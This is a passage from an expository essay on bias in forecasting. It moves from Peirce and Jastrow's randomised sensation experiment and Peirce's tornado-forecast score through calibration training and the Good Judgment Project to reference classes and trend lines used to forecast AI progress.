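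Biased data can sometimes be used to find the bias. Peirce pointed out that far more men told the census they were 21 than 20, although people usually prefer round numbers. Young men evidently wanted to seem older. A statistician can estimate how many of the men who said 21 were really 20 and correct the figures to make them more accurate.

Forecasts of AI can't be corrected in the same way, even though many of the early ones put human-level AI about twenty years ahead. A statistician can estimate roughly how many 20-year-olds to expect from the numbers of people aged 19 and 22, but we don't know how forecasts would be spread without wishful thinking, so we can't tell how much to subtract.

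### An experiment with shuffled cards

Peirce put these ideas into practice with his student Joseph Jastrow. *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) tested the German physicist Gustav Fechner's claim that there is a smallest difference people can perceive between two sensations. If Fechner was right, people comparing two weights that differ by less than this amount should be wrong as often as they are right. Peirce and Jastrow thought there was no such threshold, and that people would still be right more than half the time.

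Fechner had lifted containers he filled himself and trusted himself to say whether he felt a difference. Peirce and Jastrow instead took turns as operator and subject. The subject rested a fingertip against the beam of an adapted post-office scale. A kilogram in the pan pressed the beam against the finger, and the operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or started with it in place, removed it and put it back. The subject had to say which had happened.

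The colour of each card in a shuffled pack determined whether the operator began with an increase or a decrease, so the subject could not succeed by guessing what the operator was likely to choose. The pack had 25 cards, 12 of one colour and 13 of the other. A screen hid the operator's movements. A rubber thread lowered the small weight without noise or jolts, and a rubber cap kept the finger from feeling cold metal. But the operator saw the card and knew the right answer, so the two men had to guard against giving hints by accident. People who test AI systems face a similar problem.

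After each trial the subject also rated their confidence from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all", and a 3 meant as much confidence as anyone could have about such sensations. The table gives the results for small weights of 15, 30 and 60 grams.

| Confidence mark | Peirce: judgements | Peirce: wrong | Jastrow: judgements | Jastrow: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 3% | 62 | 3% |
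| 2 | 102 | 10% | 196 | 6% |
| 1 | 282 | 18% | 594 | 16% |
| 0 | 706 | 38% | 1,123 | 30% |

When Peirce thought he was only guessing, he was right 62% of the time. With 706 judgements, luck alone would produce a result that good less than once in a million attempts. This was strong evidence against Fechner's threshold.

The table is also an early check on something close to calibration, because it compares how sure each man felt with how often he was right. Greater confidence went with fewer errors. Peirce and Jastrow found that the average mark *m* roughly fitted the formula *m* = *c* log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of being right and *c* is a constant for each person. Under this formula, confidence is zero when the chance is 50% and rises with the odds. But the marks were not stable. When Jastrow moved on to weights of 5, 10 and 20 grams, he marked 93% of his judgements 0, although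 he was right on two-thirds of those. Peirce and Jastrow thought that his confidence had fallen because he no longer had the feeling of a 60-gram difference to compare with. How sure a forecaster feels may likewise depend on which other questions she has just answered.

Both men wanted to refute Fechner, but that wish could not help either of them name the right order, because the cards determined it. The wish could have affected the confidence marks, however, since a subject who hoped to show that people perceive more than they notice could have marked a faint leaning as 0, even without meaning to. Peirce and Jastrow concede that the marks were rough and that a 0 did not prove that the subject felt nothing.

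The randomisation had a flaw too. In the later sessions, Jastrow unconsciously got into the habit of counting the increases and decreases, and the count influenced his answers. The count was informative because every pack had almost equal numbers of red and black cards, so a run of increases made a decrease more likely. Tossing a coin before each trial would have prevented this.

Cristalli and Jackson (2023), in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*, call this the first experiment to use blinding and randomisation thoroughly. They rebuilt the apparatus around an antique postal scale and recorded 600 trials on themselves. They too were right more often than chance when they felt they were guessing, though they ran too few trials for a formal test to be worthwhile.

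### Scoring Finley's tornado forecasts

Peirce also proposed a way to separate a forecaster's skill from the ease of the task. The full table of Sergeant Finley's forecasts from the spring of 1884 follows.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's accuracy of 96.6% was below the 98.2% that he could have had by always predicting "no tornado". In *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which *Science* published in 1884, Peirce proposed a different measure. Take the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, and subtract the share of tornado-free occasions on which he wrongly predicted one:

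28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who always says "no" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and someone who always says "yes" scores 1 − 1 = 0.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, whom Ebert and Milne quote, described how Peirce arrived at the formula. In his description, an infallible prophet answers a fraction *i* of the questions, and a man who knows nothing about the future answers the rest, predicting a tornado with a fixed probability *j*. Together they predict a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* of the tornadoes and give false alarms on a share (1 − *i*)*j* of the other occasions. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves *i*. Finley's record is therefore what we would expect if the prophet had answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant man had answered the rest, predicting a tornado about one time in eighteen.

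Doolittle was making fun of Peirce's method. He said that if Peirce had imagined a djinn who makes tornadoes happen to fulfil predictions, the same reasoning would have led to another formula. That formula subtracts how often tornadoes followed a "no" from how often they followed a "yes", which gives Finley 28/100 − 23/2,703, or 0.27. Ebert and Milne side with Peirce, because a forecaster's job is to fit predictions to the weather rather than the reverse. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian research centre CAWCR, lists several other scores, including 0.36 on one that measures improvement over random forecasts and 0.23 on one that ignores the correct forecasts of "no tornado".

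Peirce's score measures something like discrimination, and it can be high even if the forecasts are biased. Finley predicted a tornado about twice as often as one occurred, yet he scored 0.52. He could even have raised his score by becoming more biased. Because tornadoes were so rare, each miss lowered his score by 1/51 and each false alarm by only 1/2,752. If he had issued 500 more warnings and only 15 of them had been right, his score would have risen to 0.64, although 93% of all his warnings would have been false alarms.

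Ebert and Milne consider this weighting an advantage when forecasting rare disasters, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. It is less attractive for technology. An enthusiast who announces breakthroughs every week could score well by catching most of the few that happen, even if investors lost money on all the other announcements. The score applies only to yes-or-no forecasts, so anyone who states probabilities also needs something like the Brier score.

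### Does the account hold up?

Peirce thought of probability as a frequency over many cases. He asked how anyone could know the chance that matter consists of atoms without statistics from many universes, and he thought personal probabilities mostly show how well an idea fits our prejudices. The first human-level AI will arrive only once, if at all, so if Peirce was right, it is hard to see what a 70% chance of its arriving by 2030 could mean.

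Mayo answers that the probability belongs to the procedure. Suppose ten well-calibrated scales show that a person's weight has not changed. We trust the result because ten such scales would very rarely all miss a real change, not because we could go on weighing forever. Similarly, a 70% forecast deserves some trust if the forecaster is well calibrated. Peirce and Jastrow did something similar when they compared their confidence with their errors. But anyone can test scales on known weights before using them, whereas forecasters of human-level AI have only their record on smaller questions.

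Peirce argued in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878) that people must not be selfish if they are to be logical, because logic requires them to identify their interests with those of an unlimited community. On this view, a government that must decide once whether to fund a fusion plant should use the method that would work best for everyone who ever faces such a decision. That is a good reason to use a sound method even for a single choice, but the government still has to work out which past decisions were similar enough to learn from.

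A more serious difficulty is that inquirers may all make the same mistake. Peirce said that induction, by which he meant testing theories by experiment, corrects its own errors if people persist with it. Mayo quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher as saying that no part of Peirce's philosophy of science has been more severely criticized. People may agree because they share data and an employer, rather than because they have found the truth. Peirce's safeguard was to compare methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways. When a survey of researchers, a prediction market and a trend line all give the same decade, their agreement is reassuring only if they don't share a source of error, such as the ties between forecasters and laboratories that Sarma and colleagues warned about.

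Peirce granted that his method would fail if a devil looked at each card before he bet on it and influenced his choice. He assumed that no such devil exists, which seems fair for card games. Technology forecasters have to assume more, because even a funding boom can push thousands of them in the same direction. Mayo's advice about scales helps here too. If nearly all of the same group's forecasts of last year's milestones were too early, that reveals a shared bias, provided that the group made enough forecasts and that the milestones didn't all depend on one event.

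Peirce's theory also makes it hard to see how a committed forecaster could begin to inquire. He says that inquiry needs "a real and living doubt", and that merely writing down a question doesn't produce one. Telling a professor to keep an open mind about a machine she has called impossible for thirty years may therefore achieve nothing. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* he is less strict. He describes passing the time in a railway station by comparing trains he will never take, and says that feigned hesitancy of this sort plays a great part in science. The professor could likewise write out the best case that the machine will work. But Peirce gives no evidence that pretending to doubt changes what anyone believes. His experiment with Jastrow suggests a more promising answer, because the cards worked without either man having to doubt his own theory.

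Twenty years after *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce said that scientists shouldn't believe their results at all. In *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, the Peirce scholar Christopher Hookway explains that Peirce meant belief on which people stake something important. A person with a stake in a result will be sorry to see it refuted, and may not test it properly. Hookway gives the example of a microbiologist who invests his life savings in his own discovery. Hookway thinks Peirce worried too much, because other scientists can still test the discovery as long as the microbiologist hasn't persuaded them all to invest. This condition is harder to meet in AI, because many of the people who know most about the technology work for the firms that sell it or own shares in them.

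Scholars also dispute whether Peirce really shows that tenacity fails. On the usual reading, he argues that stubborn people will lose confidence when they meet others who disagree. Hookway objects that this is only a psychological tendency that some people lack. The football fans in the study by Massey and colleagues must have known that other people supported other teams, yet their bias didn't fade during the season. Hookway adds that science is a strange choice for someone who wants to be rid of doubt, because it may not settle a question until long after they die.

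Hookway prefers another reading, on which tenacity fails because it conflicts with asking a question at all. Anyone troubled by two conflicting answers already accepts that there is some fact an answer should match, and a stubborn person ignores that fact. Hookway thinks that Peirce could not fully combine the two readings in 1877, and he points out that the second has force only for people willing to examine how they form their beliefs. Forecasters who publish a probability and a date have shown some willingness, since they have invited others to compare their forecast with what happens. The investor who cancels her newsletters and never states a forecast has not, and Peirce's argument gives her no reason to stop.

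## Does calibration training make forecasts less biased?

Peirce and Jastrow marked how sure they felt after each trial and then compared those marks with their errors. In calibration training, people practise this comparison by stating how confident they are in many answers, finding out how often they were right, and adjusting the numbers they give next time. This reduces overconfidence, at least on questions like the ones they practise on, but a forecaster who is no longer overconfident can still favour the outcomes she wants.

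### A training session, step by step

A trainee starts with a long list of general-knowledge questions, such as whether Rome or New York lies further north. She answers each one and states her confidence that she is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. The trainer sorts her answers by stated confidence and counts how many were right at each level. If she said 90% forty times and was right 28 times, her hit rate was 70%. On the next list she says 70% when she has the feeling she used to call 90%, and the trainer counts again. Some trainers ask for ranges instead, such as one she is 90% sure contains the length of the Danube. About 18 out of 20 such ranges should contain the true figure. If only 12 do, she needs to make them wider.

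Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. The trainees improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with three sessions, produced the same pattern. This speed suggests that people made a simple correction to their probability estimates, rather than getting better at telling what they knew from what they didn't. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

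A simple correction can make forecasts worse when the questions get easier. Suppose the trainee now says 70% whenever she feels 90% sure. On questions where she is right 70% of the time when she feels that sure, her expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. On easier questions, where she is right 90% of the time, the same habit worsens her expected score from 0.09 to 0.13.

Training on actual forecasts avoids some of this problem. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and gave them feedback before the last three. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration and reduced "overforecasting", giving probabilities that are too high overall. Overforecasting is a bias in the strict sense, so this is some evidence that training can correct bias. It is also the easiest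 kind of bias to correct with feedback, because every error is in the same direction and the feedback makes that obvious.

The boldest claims come from Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy that has trained over 1,000 people since 2001. The consultancy's founder, Doug Hubbard, reports that 80% of trainees reach perfect calibration on trivia within a few hours, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy researcher who took a shortened version of the course saw two other participants go from gross overconfidence to perfect calibration by the last set of questions.

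This result is more impressive if the final test was long. If the test consisted of ten 90% ranges, someone whose ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of getting nine or ten right. Trainees can also cheat, even without quite meaning to. They can score 90% on a twenty-question test by giving eighteen absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones.

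Hubbard also says the training predicts success with real forecasts. His evidence is his own data and at least one controlled trial, which was not randomised, so the trained group may have been better forecasters to begin with. Open Philanthropy mentions that Royal Dutch Shell's geologists, after years of calibration training, are reportedly well calibrated about which sites will produce oil. But they make that judgement at work, so their calibration doesn't show whether training on trivia would have prepared them for it.

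### How a calibrated forecaster can still be wishful

Suppose a forecaster gave each of 20 events a 70% chance. Five of the ten events she wanted happened, and so did nine of the ten she feared. That is 14 of 20, or exactly 70%, so her feedback gave her no reason to change. Yet her forecasts were 20 percentage points too high for the events she wanted and 20 points too low for those she feared.

Ordinary calibration training doesn't score forecasts of hoped-for and feared outcomes separately, so it doesn't show forecasters whether their hopes and fears bias them. Separate scoring wouldn't help with trivia questions, because hardly anyone cares which of two cities is further north.

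### Randomised training in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence on training comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which ran experiments on its volunteers during the tournaments.

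In the first year of the tournament described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training. They also randomised whether the volunteers worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of others' forecasts, or worked in teams. All the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, but they could see their scores and a leader board.

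Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed, and extend trends carefully. It also taught them to watch for overconfidence, neglecting base rates, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe. Scenario training had people imagine more possible futures, including the best and worst cases, and question their assumptions. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

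*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the experiment. The table gives its results for people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year. The paper uses a Brier scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half the published ones.

| Year | Training | Untrained: people | Untrained: Brier score | Trained: people | Trained: Brier score | Improvement |
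|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 152 | 0.210 | 119 | 0.190 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 152 | 0.210 | 113 | 0.190 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 194 | 0.195 | 205 | 0.170 | 12% |
| 3 | Expanded | 116 | 0.170 | 97 | 0.160 | 6% |
| 4 | Expanded | 131 | 0.190 | 102 | 0.175 | 7% |

An improvement of 6% to 12% is a lot for less than an hour of training, especially as it lasted for months. Practice alone seems to have done less. In the second year, untrained people who came back after a year of receiving scores did no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse. People chose whether to come back, though, so this comparison is weaker than the one between trained and untrained forecasters. The gain from training was smaller in the later years, when the module also covered political science, but the questions and many of the people had changed too, so the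 longer module may not be the cause.

It's harder to say which part of the training helped. The control group received no module, so some of the gain could have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about how to forecast, whatever the lesson was. The first year's results fit this explanation, since two quite different modules helped people who worked alone by almost the same amount. But when Mellers and colleagues included people who worked in teams or saw others' forecasts, probability training helped more than scenario training. They also found that training still helped after adjusting for how early and how often people forecast.

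In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.085 on the halved scale, against 0.245 for forecasts that untrained people explained. However, forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and questions with obvious precedents may be easier. Forecasts ticked "post-mortem analysis" had the worst score, 0.52, which Chang and colleagues think is because people conduct post-mortems after bad forecasts. The ticks are therefore a poor guide to what caused the improvement.

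### Did the training remove bias or noise?

Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that probability training "corrected cognitive biases", but they had measured accuracy, including calibration and discrimination. Training improved all of these. Satopää and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, later used their model of bias, information and noise to find out where the improvement came from.

They first reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, so bias in this analysis is a tendency to expect too much or too little change. They then estimated the bias, information and noise of the trained and untrained groups from each person's forecast 30 days before a question resolved.

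Satopää and colleagues then calculated how much the untrained group's expected Brier score would improve if it had the trained group's bias and nothing else changed. They did the same for information and noise. The results depend on the order in which the three are changed, because better information helps little when forecasts are mostly noise, so they averaged over all six possible orders. The table gives each part of the improvement as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

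| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gain from training people who work alone, and for about half of the gain from teams and from selection. (Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of each year's forecasters, whom the project put in teams together the next year. They earned their places, so the last row is not the result of a randomised experiment.)

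Training left most of the bias in place. According to the model, removing all the bias of untrained people who worked alone would have improved their score by 33%, while training's effect on bias improved it by 0.8%. Change happened on about 19% of the questions in this comparison, but the model's estimates imply that untrained people gave it an average chance of roughly 38%, and trained people 37%. Some of this excess comes from noise, because random misreading of the evidence pulls the average forecast towards 50%, but without bias the untrained group would have averaged only about 26%. Superforecasters did far better, averaging about 21% on a set of questions where change happened 20% of the time.

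This finding partly depends on how noise is defined. Suppose twenty events each have a 50% chance of happening, and a forecaster misled by irrelevant news gives 90% to ten of them and 10% to the other ten. About half of the events in each group will happen. A calibration trainer would call her overconfident, but Satopää and colleagues would call her noisy, because her forecasts are right on average and vary for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. They deliberately classify overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. Calibration training mainly aims to reduce overconfidence, so its success was likely to be counted as a reduction in noise.

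Training had little overconfidence to remove in these tournaments. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, which covers three years of them, reports overconfidence of about 3%, mostly in the most confident forecasts. Training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%.

The analysis also does not show whether training reduced wishful thinking. Wishful thinking can appear as noise in the model, so it may have been part of the noise that training removed. The project would have needed a record of people's hopes to find out.

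Satopää and colleagues concede that their noise term could contain systematic errors that the model leaves out. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the true values fairly well, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Satopää and colleagues suggest two ways in which training meant to remove bias could reduce noise instead. Trained people may better understand what probabilities mean, for example that 95% implies odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1, and so use them more consistently. Starting from a base rate also reduces noise, because forecasts vary less when people start from the same figure. Removing bias takes more work, because the forecaster has to find the *right* base rate. They warn that they are offering these explanations in hindsight, since the project had originally presented the training as a way to reduce bias.

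Scoring can also create a bias. About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters began to put too little probability on change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying to finish first. A forecaster who believes the chance of change is 5% but says 0.5% gains a tiny amount on the 95% of questions where nothing happens. She loses more on the rest, so her expected Brier score gets worse, but with luck she will finish first. Turning calibration training into a competition could create the same bias.

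### Warnings and arguing the opposite case

Telling people about a bias is the easiest way to fight it but, according to the research that Chang and colleagues review, the least effective. For confirmation bias, an earlier review found mixed results at best. People have to notice the bias while it is affecting them, which is difficult. An engineer can agree that people overrate their own projects and still believe she is rating hers accurately.

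Chang and colleagues cite research in which teaching people to use reference classes reduced their neglect of base rates more than warning them about it did. Another technique is to ask people the same question twice, which makes them examine their first answer.

The best-known instruction is to consider the opposite. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040 writes down the strongest reasons why none will, then decides whether she still believes 80%. Peirce's professor could do this without really doubting that her machine is impossible. Mellers and colleagues list explicitly considering contradictory evidence among the promising ways to improve probability estimates, and Open Philanthropy notes that some studies have found better judgements when people consider alternatives. However, Chang and colleagues complain that older studies of such techniques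 often relied on students with little motivation, a single short session, or a task designed around one bias.

Considering the opposite seems more promising than calibration training for reducing wishful thinking, because it applies to each forecast separately. The forecaster who gave 70% to both her hopes and her fears would have to argue that the events she wanted wouldn't happen and that the ones she dreaded would, and both exercises would push her in the right direction. But someone who wants to keep her forecast can always list weak objections. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people leaned further towards their assigned side when they knew it before reading the evidence, so a hopeful forecaster might do better to take the sceptical side before she starts reading. No one seems to have tested this on forecasts of technology.

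### From trivia and geopolitics to technology

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested whether generic training carries over to real forecasts. They ran an 11-week tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than half an hour of training with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. They estimated the effect by comparing students with similar recorded characteristics, which can miss unrecorded differences, and they call the result a proof of concept. It is some evidence that practising on one subject can improve forecasts on another, but football, unlike future technology, has fixed rules, hundreds of past games and a result every week.

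The Good Judgment Project's questions were more varied, ranging from bond yields to Arctic sea ice and Ebola, so it is less likely that the training worked for only one subject. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* adds that people who were accurate on one type of question tended to be accurate on others, and that nothing in the recommended practices is obviously specific to geopolitics. But it also cautions that the results may not extend to technology or to the more distant future. The tournament's questions covered events a few years ahead at most, and in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

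Training on geopolitical questions could also teach forecasters a habit that is wrong for technology. Tournament forecasters expected too much change, so a good trainer would tell them to move towards the status quo. A forecaster who kept that habit in a field where records are broken every few months would expect too little change, and her excellent results in geopolitics would make this new bias harder for her to notice.

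People who follow AI could use help with calibration. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about what would happen by 2027 and 2030. Readers had to give the probability of an event in about half of the questions. In the rest, they had to estimate a quantity, such as the value of the leading AI companies or the number of mathematical theorems that AI would be the first to prove, by giving a range they were 90% sure would contain it.

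When Carlini (2025) looked at readers' replies a few months later, he could tell without waiting for the outcomes that their 90% ranges were too narrow. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers' ranges overlapped so little that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them, even though anyone could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain to be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. That is stronger evidence than a miss on one question, because a single event can surprise many well-calibrated people at once, but calibrated 90% ranges can't keep missing half the time.

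Disagreement of this kind shows overconfidence but not bias, because it doesn't show whether the ranges were too high or too low overall. Some answers did lean towards slow progress. A few readers were 90% sure that AI still wouldn't beat half of the contestants by 2027, although Carlini thought an existing system probably already could. Many also forecast higher prices for using a language model than one company was charging by the time he wrote. As Carlini suggests, these readers may have been out of date rather than wishful. Calibration practice would not have told them what AI could already do, but it might have made them widen their ranges to allow for the possibility that they had missed something.

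Carlini's readers were volunteers filling in a web form, and he did not compare trained people with untrained ones. His results therefore show a need for training in this field, but not that training would work. A direct test would be fairly easy to run because people now forecast AI milestones every year and learn the outcomes soon afterwards. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse one such survey, covering progress in 2025. The organisers of the next one could train a random half of the entrants for an hour and ask everyone which milestones they hope for and which they dread. If training reduces only overconfidence, the trained half will give less extreme probabilities but still overestimate the chances of the milestones they hope for relative to those they dread.

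## Can base rates, trend lines or AI forecasters replace human judgement?

After training, people who hope for a particular outcome still make the forecast themselves. Another approach is to take the number from the record of similar projects, a trend line through past measurements, or a language model. This makes the forecast harder to bias, but someone still has to choose the projects, the measurements or the wording of the question, and their hopes can affect those choices.

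### Base rates and the cost of a tramline

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members guessed that the job would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert, whose own guess was in the same range, said that about 40% had never finished and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years. The team took eight years to finish the course.

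Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They call the team's first method the inside view, because the team started from the details of the project and imagined how the work would go. To take the outside view, a forecaster ignores most of those details and looks at what happened to other projects of the same kind.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner collects finished projects of the same type, works out how far each one exceeded its budget, and adds enough to the new estimate to bring the risk of an overrun down to an acceptable level. Consultants used it in 2004 on a proposed tramline in Edinburgh, which its promoters expected to cost £255 million before contingencies. Half of the past rail projects in the reference class had overrun by more than 40%, and a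 fifth had overrun by more than 57%:

Budget with a 50% chance of being enough: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million

Budget with an 80% chance of being enough: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The promoters had allowed about £320 million including contingencies, so by this method an overrun was more likely than not. Edinburgh eventually spent £776 million on a line that combined parts of this route and another. The figures aren't directly comparable, but even the cautious budget was probably much too low. The reference class contained only a few dozen rail projects, so fewer than ten determined what counted as a bad overrun.

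The UK Treasury has required a similar correction since 2003. Under its guidance on "optimism bias", which draws on a review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, officials raise their cost estimates by up to 24% for an ordinary building, 66% for unusual civil engineering, and 200% for projects that develop new equipment. They start at the top figure and may lower it as they show they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. For unusual civil engineering, it can fall to 6%. People who believe in a project can therefore still argue that it is better run than others, as the curriculum team believed about its own.

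Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with the usual project-management methods on real projects and found that it predicted both cost and time most accurately. The effect of the Treasury's rule is harder to judge. If every budget rises by 40%, fewer projects will exceed their budgets, even if nobody has become better at predicting costs. Managers may also spend the extra money because they have it. Flyvbjerg also argues that many estimates are low because planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. A planner who knows that the Treasury will add 40% can submit a lower estimate to compensate.

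A fixed uplift corrects bias in the strict sense, because it raises every estimate by the same percentage. It does not separate the projects that will overrun badly from those that won't. The forecasting training in the Good Judgment Project taught people to use base rates, but it mostly reduced noise rather than bias.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Rail planners can disagree about whether to group trams with metros, but they have finished railways to count. Nobody has built human-level AI, so a forecaster has to decide what counts as a comparable attempt. Suppose she uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts, after *n* failures in a row, as *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). At the end of 2026 she could apply it in several ways.

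| What counts as an attempt | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|
| Each year since AI became a field in 1956 | 10/81, or 12% |
| Each year since neural networks began to dominate it, around 2012 | 10/25, or 40% |
| Each unit of research effort, if the next decade will contain as much effort as all the years before it | about 50% |

All three are defensible. The first includes decades when computers were far too weak for the job. The second leaves out those decades, but it also excludes most of the failures, and the forecaster picked 2012 because she knew what happened afterwards. The third fits the idea that inventions come from work rather than the passage of time, but it requires a forecast of future effort.

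The rule is also open to dispute because it gives a brand-new field a 50% chance of success in its first year, which is far too high for something as hard as human-level AI. In a report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors", Davidson (2021) replaced that starting value with lower ones taken from reference classes such as ambitious but feasible scientific goals. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he thought reasonable assumptions could give anything from 1% to 18%.

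People who argue about AI forecasts call trading rival reference classes "reference class tennis". One side says AI is like fusion, always a few decades off, and the other says it is like chess programs, which beat the experts sooner than most of them expected. Satopää and colleagues warned that removing bias takes the *right* base rate. In AI forecasting, bias can enter through the choice of base rate, and the forecaster may still feel that she has set her opinions aside.

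### Where does the trend begin?

Forecasters who use trend lines don't need to find comparable cases, because they extrapolate from the technology's own past. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, times human professionals on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is how long a task takes humans when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani's (2026) summary of METR's best-known result, horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

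If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then in *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Doubling every seven months gives 2^(24/7), or about 11-fold growth, in two years. Doubling every four months gives 2^6, or 64-fold. In that time, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 54 hours at the slower rate (a bit more than a working week) and 320 hours at the faster one (two months of full-time work).

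Rates as different as these can come from the same data, because progress sped up. Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in April 2024 in its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A trend line that starts in 2019 will therefore rise more slowly than one that starts in 2024. The longer line includes more systems, so a single odd result affects it less, but the shorter one is better if something about the technology has changed. A forecaster can choose whichever period gives the answer she expected without making any mistake in her arithmetic.

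Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been hardly better than the previous one or might already have passed her forecast for December. Cotra started from a trend line, but her compromise between the two trends was a personal judgement.

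The forecaster must also decide whose progress to plot. Epoch AI's index tracks the best score from any company, and in 2024 it began rising roughly twice as fast. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), split the trend by company and found that the speed-up came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its rival Anthropic showed no speed-up until late 2025, when its pace doubled too. The leading score sped up only once, in 2024, and rose at a roughly constant rate before and after. A forecaster who mistakes the two companies' speed-ups for two accelerations of the whole field may expect a third. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company also sped up only once, perhaps because they adopted the same training method at different times.

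Trend lines can still be useful despite these choices. Epoch AI prepared its data in four different ways, for example by counting only record-breaking models or only major releases, and its main conclusions held each time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, the whole line shifts upwards but its slope stays the same. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, as it might if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best programmers, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that. Simple extrapolation also matched or beat the human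 forecasters in a 2022 tournament.

### The same progress on another graph

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a different record of the company's progress, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in 2022 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Over the next two years, the loss would fall by another 0.04 on the first line and 0.31 on the second.

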